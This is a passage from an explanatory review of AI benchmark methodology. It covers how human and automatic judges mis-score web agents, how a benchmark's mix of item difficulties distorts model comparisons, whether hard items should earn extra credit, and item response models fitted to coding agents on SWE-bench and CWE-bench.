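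| Tasks | Judged by people | WebJudge, f = 10% | WebJudge, f = 40% | WebVoyager's judge, f = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 49% | 69% | 77% |
| Medium | 25% | 26% | 52% | 67% |
| Hard | 8% | 15% | 44% | 62% |

The last three columns are calculated, not measured. With the lowest f, the total stays close to the human figure, but the easy score is 11 points too low and the hard score is nearly doubled. An evaluator who compared only the totals would miss both errors. When f is 40%, false passes make up 23% of the passes on easy tasks and 84% of those on hard ones. The gap between the easy and hard scores shrinks from 52 points to 25, and to 15 with WebVoyager's judge.

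These calculations may understate the problem, because Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge agrees less with people as runs get longer. It isn't clear why the two studies give such different values of f for WebJudge. Fara-7B may produce runs that look more successful than they are, or the people who labelled them may have applied a stricter standard. When Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs from another benchmark that human experts had labelled as successes, they rejected 8. Human judgment is the best reference available, but it depends on what reviewers accept as finished work.

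### Correct work scored as failure

Many benchmarks of web and computer use rely on programs that check for a particular answer, web address or final state. These programs can reject solutions that their developers did not foresee. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs that five such benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

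The reviewers found that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these runs the agent had done the task correctly, and in the other 7 the task was broken. Of the 23 runs marked as failures on WebArena, 5 were valid solutions, including a correct list of five book recommendations. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 8 of 57 were valid. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. None of the 24 verdicts on WorkArena, which tests the use of office software, was wrong.

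If 10.7% of a benchmark's failures are really successes, as in this sample, a score of 30% should be about 37%. That calculation assumes there are no false passes, which Dong and colleagues did not look for. Their sample also contains no runs from WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels, also supports the conclusion that fixed rules tend to report too few successes. In figures that Xue and colleagues reproduce from it, the rules passed only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful.

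WebJudge can also be too strict. Steel.dev lists a score of 78.7% from human evaluation for Navigator, an agent from Yutori, and 64.7% from WebJudge. WebJudge was too lenient with Claude 4.5, which scored 59.3% compared with 55.0% from human evaluation. An evaluator therefore cannot correct automatic scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

### The gap in 2026

The best agents now pass nearly every task on Online-Mind2Web. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists human-judged scores by difficulty band. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, gives automatic scores for GPT-5.4 when it controls the browser by writing code.

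| Agent | Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | People | 77% | 71% | 55% | 69% |
| Navigator n1, November 2025 | People | 90% | 76% | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 with Webwright | Automatic | 96% | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| Navigator n1.5 | People | 100% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Handoff, from the company Hark | People | 100% | 95% | 100% | 98% |

For the two leading agents, the gap between easy and hard tasks has almost or entirely closed. Handoff failed seven tasks, all of medium difficulty. The gap was already narrowing when agents still failed many hard tasks, so scores approaching 100% don't fully explain the change. On the logit scale, the gap was about 3.0 for Claude Computer Use 3.7, 1.9 for Operator and 1.3 for the first Navigator. It would have stayed about the same if the agents had improved equally on short and long tasks. Step count thus predicts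 failure less well for newer agents than for those of early 2025.

Careerflow is Online-Mind2Web's official partner for human evaluation, and developers pay it $3,500 to review a full set of runs. Part of the fee goes to the university group that created the benchmark. Careerflow uses several reviewers for each run. New scores appear only for agents that developers choose to submit. The tasks are public, and OSU NLP Group, which maintains the leaderboard, asks developers not to train agents on them. The maintainers replace tasks that stop working, so scores from different years do not cover exactly the same set.

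Results elsewhere are lower and harder to compare. *HyWe* (October 2026), a paper on agents that combine searching with operating websites, lists GPT-5.5 at 74.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 85.1% on WebVoyager, a gap of about 10 points. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, which no longer adds new models, GPT-5 passed 42% of tasks with the SeeAct scaffold. Princeton's *Browser Use* page lists the same model at 32% with the Browser Use scaffold.

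Agents still fail many harder web tasks. Odysseys is a benchmark of 200 tasks that span several websites, with instructions averaging 272 words. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 33.5% on it with a conventional scaffold and 60.1% with Webwright. The best score on the leaderboard in April 2026 was 44.5%. Passing every hard task on Online-Mind2Web therefore shows that an agent can handle requests of 11 or more steps on that benchmark's sites, but not that it can handle tasks as long as those in Odysseys.

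## Twenty-five benchmarks compared by the difficulty of their questions

Counting the steps a human takes can measure the difficulty of web tasks, but algebra problems and medical questions have no obvious steps to count. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (October 2026), Yifan Sun, Naicheng Yu and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from language models' results for 25 benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, logic, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. They also prove a limit on how far an uneven mix of difficulties can distort a comparison between two models.

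### How far the mix can distort a comparison

Sun and colleagues place each benchmark's items on a scale from 0, the easiest item, to 1, the hardest. Write s(z) for a model's success rate on items of difficulty z. With n items at difficulties z₁ to zₙ,

score = (s(z₁) + … + s(zₙ)) / n

Every item has the same weight, so difficulty ranges with more items count for more. The score under a target distribution is also an average of s(z), but with each difficulty weighted by the target. One model's overall lead over another is likewise a weighted average of its lead at each difficulty.

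Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch between a benchmark and a target with the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that the benchmark's items would have to move along the scale for their distribution to match the target's. A mismatch of 0.10 means that the items would have to move a tenth of the scale on average.

Their theorem uses one more quantity, the Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest rate at which one model's lead changes along the scale. Moving an item a distance d changes its contribution to the lead by at most L × d. Adding up all the moves gives

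|lead on the benchmark − lead under the target| ≤ L × mismatch

If one model leads another under the target by more than L × mismatch, the benchmark must rank the two in the same order.

Models A and B from the first section illustrate the theorem. B trails A by 5 points on easy prompts and leads by 30 on hard ones. If the easy prompts are at 0.25 on the scale and the hard ones at 0.75, the lead changes by 35 points over half the scale, so L is 0.70. Changing the mix from 80 easy prompts in 100 to 20 moves 60% of the prompts by half the scale, a mismatch of 0.30. The theorem therefore limits the distortion to 0.70 × 0.30, or 21 points. B's lead rises from 2 points to 23, which is exactly that limit.

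MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has a mismatch of 0.164 with an even spread of difficulties. If L is 1, one model's lead over another on MATH-500 can differ by up to 16.4 points from its lead on items of evenly spread difficulty. The theorem applies to true success rates, so when these are estimated from eight attempts at each problem, chance can add about 4.3 points to the limit at 95% confidence.

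The assumed L of 1 may be too low. Under the Rasch model, L can be as high as a quarter of the benchmark's range in logits, so the maximum is 1 for a range of four logits and 2 for a range of eight. An L of 2 would raise MATH-500's limit to about 33 points.

Sun and colleagues estimate question difficulty with the Rasch model. Under that model, changing the mix of easy and hard questions cannot change which of two generative models scores higher, but their theorem allows such reversals. The two are compatible only if the Rasch model is accurate enough to estimate difficulty but does not exactly describe every pair of generative models.

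### Results for the 25 benchmarks

For 21 of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 language models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, making 4 to 32 attempts at each item. They drew the models from all levels of a public leaderboard. For the four agent benchmarks, they used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 15 to 66 models with one attempt per task. They fitted the Rasch model to each benchmark, adding a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions. Leaving out any one of the 12 models changed the estimated difficulties only slightly, but a later section examines how reliable estimates from so few models can be.

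The table gives results for seven of the benchmarks. A gap is a stretch of the scale that contains no items.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch with an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
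| AMC 2023 (school mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME 2024 (harder school mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |

Sun and colleagues treat values of 0.10 or more as large for both the mismatch and the largest gap. Ten of the 25 benchmarks have a large mismatch and eight have a large gap, but only HumanEval has both. Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer, while every benchmark with a large mismatch has more than 160.

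A benchmark's length alone can produce a large mismatch. If the difficulties of 500 items follow a bell curve, the easiest and hardest items lie about three standard deviations from the middle. When those two items define 0 and 1, most of the others fall near the centre, and the mismatch is about 0.12. With 4,241 items, the extremes lie further out and the mismatch is about 0.14. MATH-500 and ScienceQA exceed these values, but three science sets from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, at 0.114 to 0.125, are about where a bell curve would put them. A benchmark with too many easy items can also have the same mismatch as one with too many hard items.

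A more serious limitation is that 0 and 1 represent different difficulties on each benchmark. Suppose a benchmark's items are spread evenly between three and five logits below a model's ability. The model would pass each item 95% to 99% of the time. After rescaling, the mismatch would be close to zero and the gaps would be tiny, so a uniformly easy benchmark would look well balanced. To notice the problem, an evaluator must compare the difficulties with the model's ability before rescaling or look at the model's success rates.

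Rescaling also makes the results sensitive to a single extreme item. If 99 items cover the range from 0 to 5 logits evenly and one lies at 10, the 99 occupy the lower half of the scale. The largest gap is then 0.5 and the mismatch is about 0.25. The extreme item might be broken, like the Terminal-Bench tasks in the first section whose reference solutions did not work. Sun and colleagues reduce this risk with a statistical prior that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

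### Gaps in coverage

Developers also use benchmarks to track a model's progress during training. A second theorem concerns improvement confined to a band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the largest gap, it may fall entirely between two items. Training would then leave the model's chance of passing each item unchanged, so no number of repeated runs could reveal the improvement. If the band is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough attempts at that item will show the change.

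On AIME 2024, which developers often use to track training in mathematics, the largest gap covers 18% of the difficulty scale. Long benchmarks have much smaller gaps, even when those gaps are wider than expected for their length. ScienceQA's largest gap covers less than 5% of the scale, though it is about 19 times as wide as would be typical if the same number of questions were spread uniformly at random across the scale.

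The theorem describes the worst case, and ordinary progress may look different. Under the Rasch model, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every item, including those on either side of a gap. An item one logit from a model's ability still gives 79% of the maximum information, so a two-logit gap makes the estimate less precise but does not hide the improvement. Sun and colleagues establish where the items lie, but their data do not show how often training improves a model only within a narrow band of difficulty.

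Their method, BenchFill, fills a gap by aiming for its midpoint. In each round, a language model rewrites four items of about the right difficulty into four variants each. GPT-5.4 checks the answers, and the 12 models attempt the variants. Because the models' abilities are already known, their results can be used to place each variant on the existing scale. The next round starts from the variants nearest the midpoint. After at most eight rounds, three or more people check the chosen item.

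Sun and colleagues added three items to each of eight benchmarks in this way. The combined width of the three largest gaps fell by 33% on average, close to the 35% possible with perfectly placed items. A simpler method with the same number of rewrites reduced it by 18%. They also used BenchFill to expand AMC 2023 and three years of AIME from 130 problems to 235 in total.

The new items were within 0.005 of their intended difficulty on average. This figure probably overstates BenchFill's accuracy, because BenchFill chooses the best variant using the same difficulty estimates that the figure summarizes. Running the models again on these items would be a fairer check. Rewritten problems also tend to test the same topics as the originals, so BenchFill can fill gaps in difficulty without covering more areas of mathematics.

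### Choosing a target distribution

Every mismatch in the table is measured against a target of evenly spread difficulties. Sun and colleagues recommend this target only when the evaluator has no information about which difficulties matter, and they support it with another theorem. Suppose an evaluator knows one model's average lead over the whole scale but not where on the scale the lead occurs. Under any uneven target, the lead could be smaller than this average, because it could lie mostly where the target has little weight. Only an even spread preserves the average wherever the lead occurs.

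The proof is valid, but its starting point already favours an even spread, because the known average gives equal weight to every stretch of the scale. If the evaluator instead knew the average lead over the questions that doctors ask in one hospital, the same reasoning would select the distribution of those questions. The theorem therefore cannot show that an even spread is neutral.

Whether items are evenly spread in difficulty also depends on the unit of difficulty. If items range from four logits below a reference model's ability to four logits above it and are evenly spaced in logits, then for 55% of them the model's chance of passing is between 10% and 90%. If they are instead evenly spaced by the model's failure rate, the figure is 83%. The set spaced in logits therefore contains far more items that the model is almost certain to pass or fail.

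A better target comes from the claim that the score is meant to support. For a claim about everyday use, an evaluator can sample real requests, estimate their difficulty and give each band of difficulty its share of the requests. The score under that target is

target score = sum over bands of (share of requests × success rate in the band)

The share of easy tasks can change which system ranks first. On Online-Mind2Web, 28% of the tasks are easy, and Operator leads Claude Computer Use 3.7 overall. If the ratio of medium to hard tasks stays the same, Claude takes the lead once easy tasks make up more than about 58% of the target mix, although its small advantage on easy tasks could be due to chance. Reporting the success rate at each difficulty level lets readers apply their own mix of tasks and judge the uncertainty.

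Evaluators can also match a target by removing items. Sun and colleagues pruned eight mathematics benchmarks towards an even spread and compared how each one ranked the 12 models with the average ranking from the other seven. The rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930 on average, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. The correlation did not improve for three of the eight benchmarks, and about 60% of the gain came from one, Minerva-Math, where it rose from 0.601 to 0.790.

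This experiment shows that changing the mix of easy and hard questions can make a benchmark agree better with others in its field. The other seven benchmarks also have an uneven spread of difficulty, so agreement with them does not establish that an even spread is the right target. Pruning also discards results that an evaluator could have kept and weighted.

### Should a hard item count for more?

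Whether it helps to give more credit for hard items than for easy ones depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If it is meant to estimate ability and the Rasch model holds, the extra credit makes the estimate worse.

Let xᵢ be 1 if a system passes item i and 0 if it fails. The Rasch model gives the result on that item the probability

e^(xᵢ(θ − bᵢ)) / (1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

If results on different items are independent once ability is given, the probability of the whole pattern is the product over the items. Write r for the total number of passes. The product is

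e^(θr) × e^(−Σxᵢbᵢ) / Π(1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

Here Σ means a sum over the items and Π a product. The system's results appear only in the factor e^(θr), which depends on them through the total r, and in the factor e^(−Σxᵢbᵢ), which depends on which items the system passed but not on its ability θ. Two systems that take the same items and get the same total therefore have the same estimated ability, whichever items they passed. Statisticians call the total a sufficient statistic for ability.

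Two items, with difficulties of −1 and 2 logits, illustrate why passing the harder one earns no extra credit. The table gives the chance of passing exactly one of them for a system with an ability of 0 and for a much stronger one with an ability of 3.

| Result | Ability 0 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes only the easy item | 64.4% | 26.4% |
| Passes only the hard item | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Ratio | 20 | 20 |

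Passing only the hard item is rare, but its probability relative to passing only the easy item is the same at both ability levels. Success on the hard item suggests high ability, failure on the easy item suggests low ability, and the two cancel. The pattern may still indicate that the Rasch model does not fit or that one of the items is faulty.

Totals are not directly comparable when systems take different items. A total of 15 on hard items can indicate more ability than 15 on easy ones, so the evaluator needs to know the items' difficulties to adjust for this. The adjustment depends on the difficulty of the items each system was given and does not add a bonus for each hard item passed.

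Unequal weights make the total score a less precise measure of ability. Suppose a system passes half of the items 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If each hard item counts three times as much as each easy one, the weighted total provides 87% as much information about ability as the unweighted total, the same loss of precision as discarding 13% of the items.

### Discrimination and guessing

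In the two-parameter model, each item has its own discrimination aᵢ, and the factor e^(θr) becomes e^(θΣaᵢxᵢ). The best score is therefore a weighted total in which each item's weight is its discrimination. An item's difficulty again does not affect its weight, so a hard item should get more weight than an easy one only if it separates systems more sharply.

Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, derive the plain total, the discrimination-weighted total and the scoring rule for the three-parameter model as special cases of a single formula. With a guessing parameter c and a chance P of passing, the three-parameter weight is

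weight = a(P − c) / (P(1 − c))

A question's weight in the best estimate of ability equals its discrimination multiplied by the probability that a pass came from skill rather than a guess. For a four-option question with a discrimination of 1, the weight is 0.97 if its difficulty is two logits below a system's ability. If its difficulty is two logits above, the weight is 0.35, because most passes at that level are lucky guesses. Where guessing is possible, the best estimate therefore gives less credit for hard questions than for easy ones.

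Weighting items by discrimination requires good estimates of it. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the Rasch model scored better than the two-parameter model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, using a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. On the other four, the two-parameter fits had technical problems. This shows that these data could not support a separate discrimination estimate for each item, though the items may still differ in discrimination.

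*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to language models. Models with similar estimated abilities could have different unweighted averages, but their discrimination-weighted averages were nearly equal. The paper notes that this agreement follows from how the fitting procedure estimates ability, so it is not independent evidence for the weights.

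Plain totals remain useful even when items differ in discrimination. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (2024) explains a result that the psychometrician David Grayson proved in 1988. If one ability underlies all the items, and more ability never lowers the chance of passing any of them, then test-takers with higher totals have higher ability on average. In many of the paper's simulations with the two-parameter model, the plain total correlated better with true ability than the model's estimate did, and the model's estimate never had a large advantage. A small sample can make estimated weights so noisy that equal weights work better.

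Extra weight for hard items is appropriate when the aim is to predict success on a target distribution that contains more of them. A laboratory that wants an assistant for unsolved research problems, for example, has good reason to weight hard questions heavily. The weighted score then estimates the share of that work the system would complete, and the weights are chosen to match the work rather than to make an ability estimate more accurate.

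### RankLLM

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RankLLM*, propose a ranking that does give more credit for hard questions. It resembles PageRank, the algorithm with which Google first ranked web pages. Each model has a competency score and each question has a difficulty score, and the two determine each other:

1. Each question divides its difficulty score equally among the models that solved it.
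2. Each model divides its competency score equally among the questions it failed.
3. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

At each step, 85% of a score comes from these shares and 15% is the same for every model or every question, which guarantees that the process converges on a single set of scores. A question's difficulty score rises when competent models fail it, and a model's competence score rises when it solves difficult questions. The 30 models were given 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. About 2% of the questions were left out because every model solved them or every model failed them.

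A model gets more credit for solving a rarely solved question because the question has a high difficulty score and few models share that score. Suppose one question has three times the difficulty score of another. If one model solved the harder question and 28 solved the easier one, the single solver receives 84 times as much credit as each of the 28. If the answer key for the harder question is wrong, that credit goes to a model that happened to give the same wrong answer.

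Zhang and colleagues tested the difficulty scores by asking 20 people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, to judge which question in each of 70 pairs was harder. The scores matched the majority's judgment on 90% of the pairs. Agreement fell to between 39% and 64% when the scores came only from models of similar size, so the method needs a varied set of models. On the full data, the method took 0.006 seconds, while their Rasch fit took about 30 minutes.

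These results support RankLLM as a way to sort questions by difficulty. They do not show how much credit a model should receive for solving a hard one. For that, Zhang and colleagues rely on a simulation with five models and 100 questions. Two of the models have the same total:

| Simulated model | Easy (70) | Medium (21) | Hard (9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| M2 | 70 | 11 | 4 | 85 |

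The simulation defines M1 as the better system because it solved one more hard question. RankLLM ranks M1 higher, while the Rasch model gives a tie, which Zhang and colleagues count as an error. But the Rasch model should give a tie when two systems have the same total on the same items. The simulation's correct answer is built on RankLLM's premise that hard questions should count for more, so the simulation cannot test that premise.

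On real data, RankLLM moves models by an average of 1.6 places from their rank by accuracy, and by four at most. The most striking change is between two weak models, Qwen2-0.5B and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite. RankLLM places Qwen2-0.5B higher because it solved more of the hard questions (5.5% against 2.4%), although it answered fewer questions correctly overall (20.2% against 30.5%). Nearly two-thirds of the questions come from multiple-choice benchmarks, where random guessing succeeds at least 10% of the time. The few correct answers to hard questions could therefore be luck, and RankLLM has no guessing parameter to correct for this.

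Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent in explaining why Gemini 1.5 Pro has a higher RankLLM score than GPT-4o despite being less accurate. They first attribute this to Gemini answering 5% more medium and hard questions. In an appendix, they report that it answered 0.6% more hard questions but 2.9% fewer medium ones.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the ranking does not depend heavily on which models take part. When they added two copies of each of the ten weakest models, the top 20 did not change. However, a ranking can be stable in this way and still reward the wrong things.

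RankLLM's weights depend on which models took part and which questions they failed, so they are in effect a target distribution that nobody chose. An evaluator who cares about hard questions can use RankLLM to identify them, then report each model's success rate on them alongside the rate expected from guessing. Reporting the rates of 5.5% for Qwen2-0.5B and 2.4% for DeepSeek-Chat-Lite would show that both models fail almost all of the hard questions, which can't be seen from their order in the ranking.

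## Item response models fitted to coding agents

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent receives a real bug report or feature request and a copy of the project's code, and it passes if the project's tests succeed after its changes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a human-checked selection from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench. Annotators also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task.

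| Estimated time | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% |

An agent that solved every task under an hour and nothing longer would score 91%. The 45 longer tasks are worth only 9 points, so the total score is a weak measure of performance on longer work. By February 2026 the leading models had reached 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. At least 50 of those must have been on tasks that an engineer could finish within an hour.

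In that month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It audited 27.6% of the set, about 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject working solutions. If those tests rejected every honest solution, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The other reason was contamination, since models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

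OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of its tasks are also broken. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

These faults affect difficulty estimates as well as scores. A fitted model treats a task with an over-strict test as hard and a memorized task as easy, because its only data are passes and failures.

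### Separating the model from its scaffold

A coding agent combines a language model with a scaffold. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the SWE-bench Verified results as a table of 500 items by 134 combinations of model and scaffold, and points out that an ability estimated from such a table partly reflects the scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split the ability in the Rasch model into two parts:

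P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

Suppose model X has an ability of 1.0 with one scaffold and 1.6 with another, while model Y has 1.8 with the first. The second scaffold adds 0.6 logits relative to the first, so Y should reach 2.4 with it. Y's predicted chance of success on a task of difficulty 2.0 is then 60%, although nobody has run Y with the second scaffold.

The split also lets an evaluator join leaderboards that have few agents in common, because such leaderboards often share models or scaffolds. Ge and colleagues tested it on held-out combinations of models and scaffolds that each appeared elsewhere in the data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On SWE-bench Verified the predictions reached 0.930, compared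 with 0.852 for predicting each task's average success rate for every agent and 0.949 for a fit that included the held-out results.

Adding the two abilities assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues found that this assumption reduced accuracy only slightly, but they expect it to become less reliable as developers train models for particular scaffolds. The method also doesn't work for an entirely new model or scaffold, because neither would have an estimated ability to add.

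### Predicting difficulty before any agent runs

Running an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so benchmark developers want to know how hard a new task is without running dozens of agents on it. Ge and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to existing results, then trained a linear formula to predict the fitted difficulties from descriptions of the tasks.

They described each task in two ways. A language model graded it on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easily an agent can verify a solution. Another model converted its text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The material included the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the state of the project's code.

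The next table gives the AUC on tasks that Ge and colleagues held out of training. Predictions in the first AUC column use only each agent's average success rate, and those in the last use difficulties fitted to all the results, including those on the held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Predicted difficulty | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
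| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (speeding up programs) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

Predicted difficulties close 54% of the gap between the first and last columns on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 when the grading model was given only the problem statement and 0.845 when it was given everything. On GSO, leaving out the reference solution lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, adding material beyond the problem statement made almost no difference.

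The extra material may not reveal the right kind of difficulty. A test that requires something not mentioned in the bug report makes a task hard for every agent, and a grader who reads both could notice the mismatch. OpenAI found many faulty tests, so some of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified may come from recognizing unfair tasks.

Predictions were less accurate when an entire benchmark was excluded from the data used to fit the formula. The best AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with about 0.91 for fitted difficulties. Ge and colleagues recommend treating such predictions as a rough first estimate, to refine once some agents have attempted the tasks.

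### Why a high AUC can accompany poor difficulty estimates

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) extends the question to 17 agent benchmarks that also cover mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and other fields. Its main dataset has 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. The paper also uses the Rasch model, but gives each combination of model and scaffold a single ability. The fitted abilities and difficulties reach an AUC of 0.937 on the results used to fit them.

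That figure shows that one ability per agent and one difficulty per task describe the results well, but not how well anyone could predict results on a new task. To show the danger of relying on AUC, Krsteski and Meyer replaced every difficulty with the same constant. The AUC was still 0.715, because able agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although these averages cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

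The first column in Ge and colleagues' results is in effect such a constant, and its AUC on SWE-bench Verified is almost the same, at 0.718. The useful evidence is therefore the increase from 0.718 to 0.841, rather than the 0.841 itself.

Krsteski and Meyer instead compare the predicted order of tasks with the fitted order, after rescaling difficulties within each benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

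| Information used | New tasks, known benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy here measures how unsure a language model is about each next word in a written attempt to reason through the task. If predicted and fitted difficulties follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.399 means that the predicted difficulties rank two tasks correctly about 64% of the time. The figure is about 58% for an unseen benchmark, where chance is 50%.

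Ge and colleagues' difficulty predictions may well be more accurate than Krsteski and Meyer's, because their method used reference solutions and tests and covered only programming. The two studies report different measures, so we cannot tell from their results how much each of these differences matters. A developer who needs to know the difficulty of a particular task still has to do trial runs with either method. But prediction takes little enough computation to be practical for sorting a large pool of candidate tasks. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that it takes about a twenty-fifth of the tokens, the units of text that models process, needed to collect ten results per task.

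Large prediction errors could also help developers choose which tasks to inspect first, instead of auditing every task or waiting for scores to stall. A task that is much harder than predicted may have a broken test or no valid solution, and one that is much easier may have appeared in training data.

### CWE-bench: the same ranking with more information

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair security weaknesses in 250 software projects. The agent is told what the software does and which attackers to expect, but not where the weaknesses are or how many exist. It passes only if its changes block the prepared attacks and the software's normal functions still work. Eleven agents each attempted every task four times.

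The four best agents finished within three points of each other. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2%, with Muse Wonder (66.1%) and Gemini 4 Argon (65.0%) between them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted the Rasch model, which ranks the agents in the same order as their pass rates because every agent attempted each task the same number of times. The model also places every task on the same scale as the agents.

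The fitted positions suggest three tiers of agents. On the task of median difficulty, the four leaders have a predicted chance of success of 77%. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 the figure is 61%, and for the remaining five agents it is 42%. In logits, each tier is about 0.77 above the next. That spacing can be used to compare the tiers on tasks of other difficulties:

| Task | Top tier | Middle tier | Lower tier |
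|---|---|---|---|
| Easy enough for the top tier to pass 95% of the time | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Median difficulty | 77% | 61% | 42% |
| Hard enough for the top tier to pass half the time | 50% | 32% | 18% |

The first and last rows are calculated from the median row. They show how the same difference in ability produces gaps of different sizes on different tasks. A buyer with mostly easy repairs would gain less from a top-tier agent than it would on the median task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.04 per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Claude Opus 5.5.

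Sixty-six tasks lie above the strongest agent's ability, so its predicted chance of passing each one is less than half. This count describes the remaining headroom better than the 20 tasks that no agent solved, because a task that one agent passed once in 44 attempts no longer counts as unsolved, even though agents are far from solving it reliably. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, the 95% interval for the count ran from 48 to 78 tasks. An interval this wide is unsurprising, because 44 attempts would give a task's difficulty a standard error of 0.30 logits even if every agent had an even chance of passing it.

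A single ability value leaves out some differences between the leading models. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. The Rasch model assigns the two almost equal abilities, so it predicts almost the same number of mixed results for both. Someone who can retry a failed repair has a reason to prefer Claude, which passed 198 tasks at least once, compared with 182 for GPT-6 Astra.

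This fit also cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Eight of the models ran in OpenCode, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 Astra each ran in a scaffold that no other model used. Ge and colleagues' method could separate the two effects only if at least some models ran in more than one scaffold.

### Few models and many items

Item response theory was developed for examinations in which thousands of people answer a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks often test a dozen models on thousands of items. Many standard estimation methods also assume that abilities follow a bell curve, whereas models tend to form clusters, such as leading systems and small ones.

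Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these differences matter. They took item properties and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results under three item response models. Because the true values were known, they could check the estimates against them. They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 combinations of conditions:

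- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that make the results most probable, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many random samples from the range of values that fit the data.
- Variational inference approximates that range with simpler distributions and is much faster.
- PSN-IRT trains a pair of neural networks, one for models and one for items.

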